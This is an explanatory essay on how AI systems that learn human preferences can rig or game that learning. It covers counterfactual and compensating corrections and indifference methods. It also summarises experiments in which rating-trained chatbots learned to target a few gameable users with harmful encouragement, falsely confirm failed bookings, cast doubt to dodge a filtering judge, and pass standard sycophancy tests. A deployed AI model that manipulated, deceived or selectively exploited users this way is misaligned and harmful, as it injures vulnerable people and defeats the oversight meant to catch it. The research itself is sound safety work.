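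The result changes if the system predicts behaviour with one model and infers preferences with another. Suppose the predictive model correctly forecasts that anyone given heroin will say they like it. The other model still treats that statement as 80% reliable, so hearing it raises the probability that the user likes heroin from 40% to 73%. Giving her heroin then has an expected value of about 2.3, so the system does it to elicit the statement. Taylor knew of nobody who had advocated such a design as a good way to learn human values.

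Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2020, in a discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, a later post by Armstrong. He distinguished an "estimator", which infers the reward function, from a "controller", which acts. If a developer trains the controller against a fixed estimator, the controller can learn information the estimator lacks and use it to mislead the estimator. In an assistance game, one policy does both jobs and maximises expected reward under the original prior. The best policy can't rig its own learning, because its beliefs about the reward function must obey the laws of probability. With a bad model of people, it might still give someone heroin to find out whether she likes it, take her request for more at face value and continue. But it wouldn't have given her the first dose in order to produce that request.

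In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong replied that a system can do the same harm without misleading any part of itself. Suppose it learns that a person refuses heroin when asked beforehand, but asks for more once she has had some. If the system assumes, as assistance games usually do, that people know their own reward function and try to communicate it, it needs a reward function that fits both facts. Such a function gives heroin a low value if the system asks first and a high value if it gives the drug without asking. Not asking first is then the right choice according to both the estimator and the controller.

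Ruling out conditional reward functions of this kind wouldn't work, because many ordinary wishes are conditional. People want food when they are hungry, and may want an operation only if they have consented to it, which gives a system a reason to persuade them to consent. A developer also can't forbid every action that changes someone's tastes. Armstrong's example is a person who dislikes strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Gently encouraging someone to try strawberries seems acceptable and forcing heroin on them doesn't, but that distinction depends on human judgements that the system would have to be given or learn.

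Shah agreed with most of this. He had claimed only that the best policy in an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to that game's prior, and he didn't think this made the policy safe. Armstrong acknowledged that he had misread the original point. He agreed that a system can't rig its learning if the prior and the updates concern things truly beyond its influence, but warned that many processes only seem to meet this condition. For example, a system might start with equal probabilities for two goals and update on what its programmer says. It appears to be learning a fact, but it can influence what the programmer says.

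In the population of 1,000 families, Shah and Christiano's approach removes the system's motive to choose which parent to ask. The advantage of 0.45 arose because whichever parent the system asked became right by definition. A single consistent model has to specify, before the system asks anyone, how likely each career is to be right in the 50 families where the parents disagree. Asking either parent is then worth the same amount: 5.5 if the mother is right in half of those families, 5.725 if she is right in all of them, and 5.275 if the father is right in all of them.

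But the parents' answers are the same in all three versions, so they can't show which assumption is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem in human behaviour generally. If the developer assumes that the mother is right when the father is, the system will give 50 families the wrong answer without rigging anything. The assumption makes no difference for the 950 families whose parents agree.

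Researchers have since made assistance games more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents them as an alternative to ordinary training from human feedback, which gives an assistant little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goals or ask clarifying questions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, provides the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly.

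However, an assistant can again have a reason to interfere with a person who doesn't see everything or who makes mistakes. *Observation Interference* (2024) studies games in which the person and the assistant each have partial information. It finds that the assistant can have a reason to interfere with what the person observes, because it can learn about her preferences from her reaction. This reason disappears if she plays optimally or can communicate her preferences directly. But if she makes the random errors that the Boltzmann model describes, those errors can also give the assistant a reason to interfere.

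## Counterfactual corrections and what they do to rare types

Armstrong and colleagues describe two ways to remove a system's incentive to rig what it learns without changing how it interprets feedback. A default-policy correction replaces the reward function the system has learned with the one it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. An algebraic correction keeps what the system learned but adds a compensating reward after each action, so that no action changes the expected result. Both depend on the developer's choice of default, which greatly affects a few users but makes little difference to most.

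### The reward the system would have learned

A developer could tell a new system to maximise the reward function written on a note that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The system can't change the note, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction instead refers to the note that will be in the envelope in an hour, the system can write that note itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose telling the system to maximise the reward function that someone would have put in the envelope in an hour if the developer had never turned the system on. The system can still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

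In general, for each environment,

P(reward function | environment) = Σ P(history | default policy, environment) × P(reward function | history)

where the sum runs over complete histories. An environment includes the people in it. For each kind of user, the system works out which conversations the default policy would have led to, and what the original learning process would have concluded from them. It uses the real conversation only as evidence about which environment it is in. Its own policy doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't change the result by acting differently.

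In the grid experiment with the two parents, the default policy was to keep moving east, which takes the agent straight to the mother, two squares away, and ends the episode. The mother's answer counted as correct only because of this default. If the default had been to move west, the father's answer would have counted as correct instead.

The default policy can be slow or annoying because the system never has to carry it out. For example, a developer could choose a 50-question interview, and the assistant would only have to predict how it would turn out.

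### Choosing a default

In 950 of the 1,000 families the parents agree, and in the other 50 the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". Those 50 children become bankers if the default is to ask the mother, and doctors if it is to ask the father. The system no longer gains anything by choosing the parent with the convenient answer, but the developer's choice of default now decides what these children become. The other 950 families get the same result either way, so a developer who tests both defaults on typical families will see no difference.

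The same goes for the chatbot that asks users whether they want short answers. The 50 users who agree to any suggestion get brief answers if the default question is "Shall I keep this short?" and detailed ones if it is "Shall I go into detail?"

The 50 families can also change what the system does in the others. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, but the system can reach only the father. He says "doctor" in 525 families, and in 50 of those the mother would have said "banker", a chance of 9.5%. As before, taking the money is worth 10 to a banker and taking the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. The money therefore has an expected value of 0.95 and the stethoscope 0.90, so the system takes the money in all 525 families, although both parents say "doctor" in 475 of them. If only 4% of families were mixed, it would take the stethoscope whenever the father said "doctor". The system is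 maximising expected reward with incomplete information about the mother's answer, not rigging the outcome.

A default of doing nothing may seem neutral, but it can make the correction fix an assistant's starting probabilities permanently, because an assistant that does nothing gets no feedback and so would have learned nothing. In the grid, an agent that asks nobody considers the two careers equally likely. With this default, the corrected agent would take the money in every family, whatever the parents said. The default does work for the envelope, because somebody would have written a note anyway.

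In the population with 5% atypical users, such an assistant would treat every user as having a 5% chance of being atypical. With the settings from the table of brief and detailed picks, it would give everyone detailed answers 98% of the time. A user could ask for brevity every day without any effect, because she would have said nothing if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant's behaviour is predictable, but it serves atypical users no better than a system that can't tell users apart.

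How much the default matters depends on what the system is learning. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a post by Armstrong, one reader distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time now, from ambitious ones, such as how the universe should be in the long run. The reader argued that people have no coherent ambitious values until they go through a process of reflection. Armstrong replied that narrow values are the same in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious ones depend much more on the details. A preference for short answers is a narrow value, and most users would express it under any reasonable default. But for the 50 suggestible users, even this preference depends on how a question is worded.

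The developer also has to settle these matters early. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who discovers an overlooked type of user after release would have to choose between leaving the process alone and reopening it to influence.

### Predicting what a rare user would have done

The default-policy correction requires a system to predict feedback that nobody gave. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses when this is possible. Its example is a grid in which an agent should collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the mistake, but the agent can also step on two squares that change the reward function directly. An ordinary agent uses those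 squares to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both. A counterfactual agent has a default policy of going to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how she responds to visits, it predicts that she would have switched the reward to diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only remaining reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. One assumption is that the user's corrections affect the world only through the agent's behaviour. The agent may still seek information in harmful ways, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

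They also point out that inferring the user's wishes directly requires a model of how wishes lead to feedback, which a designer has to supply because nobody observes the wishes. The counterfactual agent only has to predict the feedback, which it can learn to do from experience if people respond in stable ways. This seems helpful for atypical users, for whom the standard choice model often fails. But the original learning process still has to turn the predicted feedback into a reward function. A user who always picks brief answers because she is in a hurry would also have picked them under the default policy, so the system would still misread her choices even after the correction removed its influence on them.

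Predictions are also less accurate for rare users. Suppose a developer tries the default policy on 200 random users, 190 typical and 10 atypical. If about half of each group would ask for brief answers, the standard error of the estimated share is 4 percentage points for typical users and 16 for atypical ones. Estimating the groups separately also requires knowing who is atypical. Otherwise, the system will predict that an atypical user would have behaved roughly like everyone else.

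Everitt and colleagues note that the system may also disregard a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. If the default policy only asks about length, the user whose screen reader garbles tables never sees a table and never complains about one. When the real assistant shows her a table and she objects, her objection doesn't change what the system would have learned under the default policy, so the assistant may keep using tables. A typical user loses little from this, because the developer probably designed the default around common complaints. Everitt and colleagues suggest building the agent so that it doesn't resist changes to the learning process. The user could then switch off the counterfactual calculation and have the agent follow its current reward function.

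In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested counterfactual predictions on simulated users. A recommender has to recommend something, so they approximated doing nothing with a recommender that picks items at random. They trained a neural network on records of simulated users interacting with other recommenders, and it predicted fairly well how users' tastes would drift under the random one.

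They then scored recommenders on how well the recommendations suited users' actual tastes, their initial tastes, and the counterfactual tastes they would have had with random recommendations. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for actual tastes, −0.08 for initial ones and −1.09 for counterfactual ones, because it had shifted users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. When the researchers also rewarded it for suiting users' initial and counterfactual tastes, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. A version trained on the network's predictions, without access to the simulated users, did about as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

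But these simulated users all started with similar tastes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could have predicted a rare type. The random default may also be less neutral for such a user. In the simulation, people gradually adopted tastes that suited the content they expected to see. If real people do the same, someone with a rare interest would seldom see anything about it in a random feed and would drift towards more common interests. The correction would then treat this drift as natural and penalise a recommender that kept showing her favourite subject.

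Even a perfect prediction may be a poor guide to what someone wants now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. One evaluates each moment by the preferences the user would have had if the system had never acted. This works for the paper's example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them once he believed them. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment shows him the first conspiracy theory, for a reward of −100, because each later one earns 100. Showing him conspiracy theories is always a bad idea according to the preferences he would have had without the system.

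The same objective fails for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Without encouragement he never starts writing, so he keeps the ambition. A system guided by his counterfactual preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, giving him a reward of −10 per step by his real preferences. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. They argue that where this is especially hard, developers should be even more careful about influencing people.

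### What "would have" means

In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Armstrong distinguishes four ways to reason about what didn't happen. He imagines a murder trial in which a journalist giving evidence blurts out that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if the journalist hadn't said it. An assistant faces a similar task if it has flattered a gameable user into approving a poor answer and must work out what it would have learned without the flattery.

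With a causal counterfactual, the juror sets the brawl to "false" and cuts the links to its causes, but keeps everything he has observed. He then has to explain why the journalist and the judge talked about a brawl that never took place. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain this, but there would be no need for one if the accused were guilty, so the juror ends up believing he is innocent. Similarly, an assistant that deletes the flattery but keeps the approval has to find another explanation for the approval, most obviously that the user liked the answer.

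With an evidential counterfactual, the juror cuts no causal links, so he also revises his beliefs about what came before. Suppose the accused has the gang's tattoo, and everyone in the gang took part in the brawl. To imagine that the accused wasn't in the brawl, the juror may have to imagine a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep. Similarly, suppose the assistant flatters only users who seem insecure. If it imagines not flattering this user, that is evidence that the user is secure, so the assistant works out what a typical user would have said instead.

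Armstrong's third option is to imagine the closest possible world, even if it contradicts some observations. The juror imagines a trial in which nobody mentioned the brawl. This option suits the assistant better because it can remove the approval along with the flattery, but it requires a measure of how far apart two worlds are. The real world might be close both to one in which the same user rejects the answer and to one in which a less gullible user approves it, and these two worlds lead to opposite conclusions.

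The fourth option is for a juror who knows too much, such as a friend of the accused who watched the brawl. He can't easily imagine not knowing what he knows, so he reasons as an ordinary juror would about an ordinary defendant. This makes a trial fairer, but the same correction in reward learning replaces a rare user with an average one.

Armstrong concludes that the right choice depends on why someone wants the counterfactual. A commenter suggested giving a separate reasoning process only the permitted observations. An assistant could do this by discarding all feedback that followed flattery, but it might then have very little feedback left from the users who are easiest to flatter.

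The default-policy formula avoids the juror's conspiracy because it recomputes the whole conversation, including the approval. But it still uses the real approval to infer the user's type. If the system's list of types includes gameable users, an approval that followed flattery raises the probability that the user is one of them. Otherwise, the system will again infer that she liked the answer.

### Compensating for each action

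The algebraic correction doesn't require the system to pretend that anything else happened. After each action, the system adds the following term to whatever reward function it learns:

compensation = expected reward function before the action − expected reward function after the action

Both expectations assume that the system follows the default policy from then on. If an action would shift the expected reward function, the compensation shifts it back by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this makes any learning process unriggable.

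Suppose the default is to ask nothing and use reward function R. If the system asks, a share q of users request R and the rest request another reward function, R′. The expected result is R before the question and qR + (1 − q)R′ after it, so the compensation is (1 − q)(R − R′). Adding this to each request gives

after a request for R: (2 − q)R − (1 − q)R′

after a request for R′: (1 − q)R + qR′

The middle row of the table is an example from the paper, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

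| Share requesting R | Result of requesting R | Result of requesting R′ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05R − 0.05R′ | 0.05R + 0.95R′ |
| 50% | 1.5R − 0.5R′ | 0.5R + 0.5R′ |
| 5% | 1.95R − 0.95R′ | 0.95R + 0.05R′ |

In the top row, the default matches what typical users want. R rewards detailed answers and R′ rewards brief ones. Both groups get roughly what they asked for. A default-policy correction with the same default would give everyone R, so atypical users do much better here.

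The bottom row applies if the developer has made brief answers the default, perhaps because they are cheaper, although only 5% of users want them. R now rewards brevity and R′ rewards detail. The 95% who ask for detail get a reward function that is almost entirely about brevity, because their requests are so common that the correction treats them as a shift to cancel. If R and R′ each give 1 to the kind of answer they reward and 0 to the other, and β is still 0.25, these users get brief answers 97% of the time.

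The 5% who wanted the default all along get the same compensation as everyone else, although their requests didn't shift anything, so their reward function has a weight of −0.95 on R′. If R and R′ are exact opposites, this only strengthens the preference for brevity. It does more harm if the two measure different things. Suppose R rewards short answers and R′ rewards links to sources. A user who asks for short answers, and never said she disliked links, then gets an assistant that earns reward by removing links even where this doesn't make the answer any shorter.

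In the original process, a learned reward function is always R, R′ or a mixture of the two. In the corrected process, the weights on R and R′ still add up to 1, but one can be negative. The average over all users is still exactly R in every row, so a developer who checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

Oddly, the formula also gives a rare user's request less weight the more confidently the system predicts it. The share q is the system's probability for the user at hand, given the data so far. Suppose detailed answers are the default, only a direct request changes the learned reward function, and earlier clicks merely help to predict that request. If the system asks an atypical user straight away, q is 0.95, and her request for brief answers gets a weight of 0.95. If it first observes her clicks and puts the probability that she will ask for brevity at 95%, q falls to 0.05, and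 so does the weight on her request.

These problems disappear if asking is the default. The question then needs no compensation, and all users get what they request. If the system doesn't ask, the compensation changes R to qR + (1 − q)R′, the average of what users would have said. But the developer still has to choose how to word the question and whom to ask, and these choices again decide the outcome for suggestible users and for families whose parents disagree.

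### Extreme rewards for very rare types

To prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, Armstrong and colleagues construct one by adding up what the system would have learned from each question it could have asked:

reward function for an environment = starting average + Σ (change that each possible question would have caused)

This sum can become extreme when there are more than two people to ask. Suppose the child can ask any one of five relatives, each of whom independently says "banker" with probability 0.95. B and D are the banker and doctor reward functions. The starting average is 0.95B + 0.05D. Hearing "banker" would change it by 0.05(B − D), and hearing "doctor" would change it by 0.95(D − B). The table applies the paper's construction to this case.

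| Relatives who would say "doctor" | Share of families | Assigned reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 1.2B − 0.2D |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2B + 0.8D |
| 2 | 2.1% | −0.8B + 1.8D |
| 3 | 0.1% | −1.8B + 2.8D |
| 4 | 0.003% | −2.8B + 3.8D |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | −3.8B + 4.8D |

A family in which all five relatives say "doctor" gets the reward function −3.8B + 4.8D. A system with this reward function would gain 3.8 from any action that reduced the banker reward by 1, although none of the relatives asked it to work against banking. The result is already odd for one family in five, where four of the five relatives say "banker" but the assigned reward function mostly rewards becoming a doctor.

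None of this changes what the child does in the original situation, where it asks one relative and hears one answer. If the answer is "doctor", the child still doesn't know what the other four would say. The assigned reward function, averaged over all the families that remain possible, is exactly D. The extreme values matter only if the child learns the family's type another way, such as from a letter that lists all five opinions.

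The developer can prevent this by including the other route in the model from the start, so the danger comes from information that the developer didn't anticipate. Armstrong and colleagues describe a variant in which both parents write down their answers, the child chooses which one counts, and then both answers become visible. The construction above would have to assign two different reward functions to a family whose parents disagree. To avoid that, Armstrong and colleagues add twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The rewards in the sixteen environments then balance out, and the child behaves as before.

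The construction isn't unique either. In the original example with two parents, the paper gives another assignment that works equally well: 2B if both parents say "banker", 2D if both say "doctor", and zero if they disagree. If the system learned that the parents disagreed, its reward function would weight both careers equally under one version and be zero under the other. Armstrong and colleagues use the construction to prove their theorem and don't propose it as a design. But it shows that a process can be uninfluenceable, and behave well on every history its designer considered, while its reward function for a rare type is arbitrary.

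### Making a system indifferent

Some related methods are meant to make a system indifferent to a particular event, so that it neither causes nor prevents it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates them with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot decides who gets a wristband for adults. Half the visitors are adults, and people look their age two-thirds of the time. The robot can ask for ID, but this lowers its reward by 1. A human later checks 1% of visitors, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without.

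A robot that maximises the total gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns 0.99 per visitor, while honest guessing at the door earns about 0.50.

One solution is a default-policy correction, which makes the reward for a drink depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot then stops handing out wristbands just to sell drinks and serves only people it believes to be adults. But it doesn't check IDs, because a check would lose it more reward than it could gain. An adult who looks young therefore gets no wristband and no drink unless a human happens to check her ID. The corrected reward favours serving her, as the default policy would have done, but the robot lacks the evidence that she is an adult.

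In Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual, the robot earns 1 for serving a drink to an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, but only if a human checks that visitor. The robot can't tell whom the human will check, so it has to treat every visitor as someone who might be checked. Unlike a default policy, this gives people real control, because the outcome depends on something that actually happens. But a system that has to learn from these checks will learn about rare users slowly. Checking 1% of 1,000 users reaches about ten people, with a 61% chance of missing all 50 atypical users.

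Another method, effective disbelief, makes the robot act as if it were certain that a human would check every visitor. The designer can do this without giving the robot a false belief, by giving it a constant reward whenever no check takes place. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this produces the same behaviour, provided that the robot can't affect the chance of a check. At the concert, this again leads the robot to serve the people it believes to be adults. But both methods rely on the human's judgement. If the checker always rejects a valid but unfamiliar foreign ID, the robot has a reason to refuse everyone who carries one.

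The last method deals with a planned change from one reward function to another. At the moment of the change, the robot receives compensation equal to the reward it could still have expected under the old function, minus what it now expects under the new one. This cancels any gain from preparing for the change, so the robot assesses ages honestly at the door and then sells drinks to whoever has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the robot would lose nothing by deleting the compensation, so they suggest making it slightly incomplete, which gives the robot a small reason to keep it.

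This would remove any motive for an assistant to cause or resist a change in a user's preferences, but also any motive to prepare for one. Suppose 5% of users are about to lose the ability to read long texts, and the assistant is helping each user organise years of notes. An indifferent assistant would organise each user's notes for long reading until that user's preferences changed, even if it could see the change coming and a more flexible arrangement would have suited the other 95% almost as well.

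## Training that finds and exploits a few users

A chatbot can end up steering users towards approval without any plan to do so. If a developer trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, training reinforces whatever earned a thumbs up, including flattery that worked on only a few people. In 2024, Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test how far this can go in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

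### Rewarding approval

The experiments covered four settings with 28 variations between them.

| Setting | Variations | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy talk** | 12 | A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| **Booking** | 4 | A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
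| **Advice on actions** | 8 | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| **Political questions** | 4 | A user from one of four political camps asks about an issue | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down". They then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses single ratings and doesn't need comparisons between two answers. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising.

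In the first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. At the start, it behaved well in nearly all conversations, except some about risky actions. Within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful behaviour, which then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called this a clever plan and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice. The speed of the change surprised the researchers, because KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the best-rated replies often went directly against its safety training.

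In the booking setting, users rewarded lies because they couldn't see that the booking had failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory of such cases. Suppose a real booking is worth 10 to a user, an honest error message 2 and a false confirmation 0. If she thinks a confirmation is 90% likely to be genuine, it looks worth 9 to her, so training on her ratings favours the lie over the honest message. Lang and colleagues call the difference between 9 and 0 an overestimation error, and a policy that increases such errors engages in "deceptive inflation". Assuming that the same events always look the same to the person giving feedback, they prove that a policy trained on that feedback must inflate its results deceptively, give up real value to make a good impression, or do both, unless it is the best policy available.

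### Targeting 2% of users

No user in the booking setting could see the failed call, so all were equally exposed. In therapy talk, Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic to make everyone gameable, because many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement they know is bad for them. They mixed two kinds of user. Gameable users, whose profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The other profiles described independent people, whose ratings favoured good advice. The chatbot could read each user's profile, as if it had saved the details from earlier conversations.

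Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of users. It gave gameable users about as much harmful encouragement as it did when they made up a larger share of users.

Ratings reward this kind of discrimination. Suppose honest advice gets a rating of 7 from everybody, while encouragement gets 9 from gameable users and 2 from the rest. Among 1,000 users, 50 of them gameable, honest advice for everyone averages 7.00 and encouragement for everyone averages 2.35. A chatbot that encourages only the 50 and gives everyone else honest advice averages 7.10, so a company that tracked average ratings would see a slight improvement.

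The way training examples were chosen may also have magnified the influence of the 2%. The best-rated sixteenth of 1,000 conversations is about 62 conversations. If 20 of the 1,000 are with gameable users, who give the highest ratings whenever the chatbot encourages them, those users supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

In a summary of the work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples of gameable users matters more than their share of the data. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training data. Similarly, it can learn how to treat gameable users once it has seen enough of them and can tell them apart from everyone else. On this view, a large company could have plenty of examples even if only a very small share of its users were gameable.

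### The cues that give users away

With the ratings above, encouragement raises the chatbot's expected rating only if the available cues make a user more than 71% likely to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a cue that is 2.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that level. If 5% are gameable, the cue has to be 47.5 times as common, and at 2%, more than 120 times. The chatbot therefore needs clearer cues when gameable users are rarer, and the profiles in the experiment with 2% provided clear ones.

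In another experiment, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned that users who liked red were gameable and those who liked blue weren't, and it learned this faster than it had with profiles that implied gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. Deleting words like "gullible" from stored profiles wouldn't solve the problem, because any detail that correlates with gameable feedback can serve as a cue.

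Other experiments removed the profile. When the opening message revealed little about the user, the chatbot struggled to distinguish gameable users from others in conversations with a single reply, but had no trouble when it could reply twice. When the opening messages were identical, so that it could learn about users only from their responses, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

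At those rates, if half of users are gameable, they account for 79% of the harmful conversations, which is enough for encouragement to raise average ratings in the example above. If only 5% of users were gameable, they would account for one in six harmful conversations. Encouragement would then lower average ratings, and training would favour a more cautious chatbot. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the mix of users.

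Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't use a trick only on the one rater who falls for it. By contrast, an ordinary user rates a conversation in which she has told the chatbot about herself.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through published tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They expected the tests to detect the change, because harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. But even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before. Chatbots trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

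The likely reason is that the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular input. They usually study backdoors that an attacker has planted, but here ordinary training on ratings created one.

Testing the chatbot on a random sample of its users might not reveal the problem. If 2% of users are gameable, a sample of 100 would typically include about two, and the average score would hardly change even if the chatbot treated both badly.

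A reader of the summary asked whether the tests would show harm if they included the context of a gameable user. Williams and colleagues guessed that adding this cue would make the results much worse. They also thought a company could feasibly run regular tests with every user's stored profile, though these would probably miss some harmful behaviour. A tester adding the cue by hand would first have to know what it was, and few people would think to try favourite colours.

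The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. According to the user's profile in one test, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him painfully. The chatbot concluded that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right" and that taking the drug was in his best interest. Training had distorted the chatbot's reasoning even though it hadn't written any during training. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But a monitor that searched it for admissions of bad intent would seldom have found any.

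### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding examples from two public safety datasets to the training data. This had little effect, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. In therapy conversations, the added examples improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but did not make it much less harmful to users, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

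They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving the judge a simple instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway from borderline replies that the judge had let through. If users rate a mildly indulgent reply above a neutral one, training makes the chatbot more indulgent, and it can become more indulgent than any reply in its training data. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was rejecting almost all the chatbot's conversations, and it could still have blocked many of those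 replies before they reached users.

In the booking setting, the judge caught the chatbot's lies about successful bookings. The chatbot then learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge mostly let this through, and a user would also find it harder to notice than a missing ticket. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which training models to be truthful can instead reward deception that is harder to detect.

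### Simulated users and small models

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The booking tool never worked, and users who took up a harmful activity on the chatbot's advice had a good experience and could reward the chatbot for it, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, so their results don't measure how common it is in real products. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because only a few real people would need to respond this way.

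The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. All these models are small by today's standards. A more capable model might detect subtler cues, but its safety training might also be harder to undo, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger. They also don't show what happens in long conversations. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two.

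Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024) for evidence from real people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators on factual and coding questions. This supports the general mechanism, but it is not evidence that models target a minority of users.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative techniques from how much it changes people's beliefs and decisions. A low average on the first measure wouldn't rule out targeting, because the model might still use such techniques on a few participants.

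Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if developers fit a separate model to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues for personalisation, acknowledges that learning someone's preferences gives a system powerful ways to manipulate them.

### A recommender that exploits every user

Williams and colleagues divided users into those who were gameable and those who weren't. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a video recommender whose users can all be exploited, but in different ways. Each day, the system picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user and earns a point if she watches it to the end. Five numbers describe what she enjoys, such as particular genres or characters, and five describe which tricks work on her, such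 as cliffhangers. Each video has ten corresponding numbers. Write D for the distance between the video and her preferences, and T for the distance between the video's tricks and her weaknesses. Then

P(she watches to the end) = e^(−D² − T²)

value of watching to her = 10 − 100 × D²

The value of watching is measured relative to whatever the user would have done instead of watching, which counts as zero. Tricks make her more likely to keep watching but don't make watching more valuable.

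Suppose one video suits her tastes but uses tricks that don't work on her, with D² = 0.05 and T² = 0.70. She has a 47% chance of finishing it, and watching it is worth +5 to her. Another suits her less well but uses tricks that do work on her, with D² = 0.15 and T² = 0.10. She has a 78% chance of finishing that one, so the recommender shows it to her, although watching it is worth −5 to her.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users. On average, users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a recommender that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses, and the value to them was about −2.4. They finished only about 46% of the videos chosen by an aligned system, which always picked the video closest to the user's preferences, but the value to them was about +3. A company that measured success by completed videos would prefer the first recommender, even though it left users worse off.

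Other recommenders in the simulation had to learn about their users from what they watched. One started with information about only a user's preferences and served her relatively well at first, then worse as it learned her weaknesses. Another started with information about only her weaknesses and exploited them, then improved as it learned what she liked. Both approached a result of about −2.4. Preferences and weaknesses enter the formula for watching in the same way, so a system that only predicts what she will finish does not need to distinguish them.

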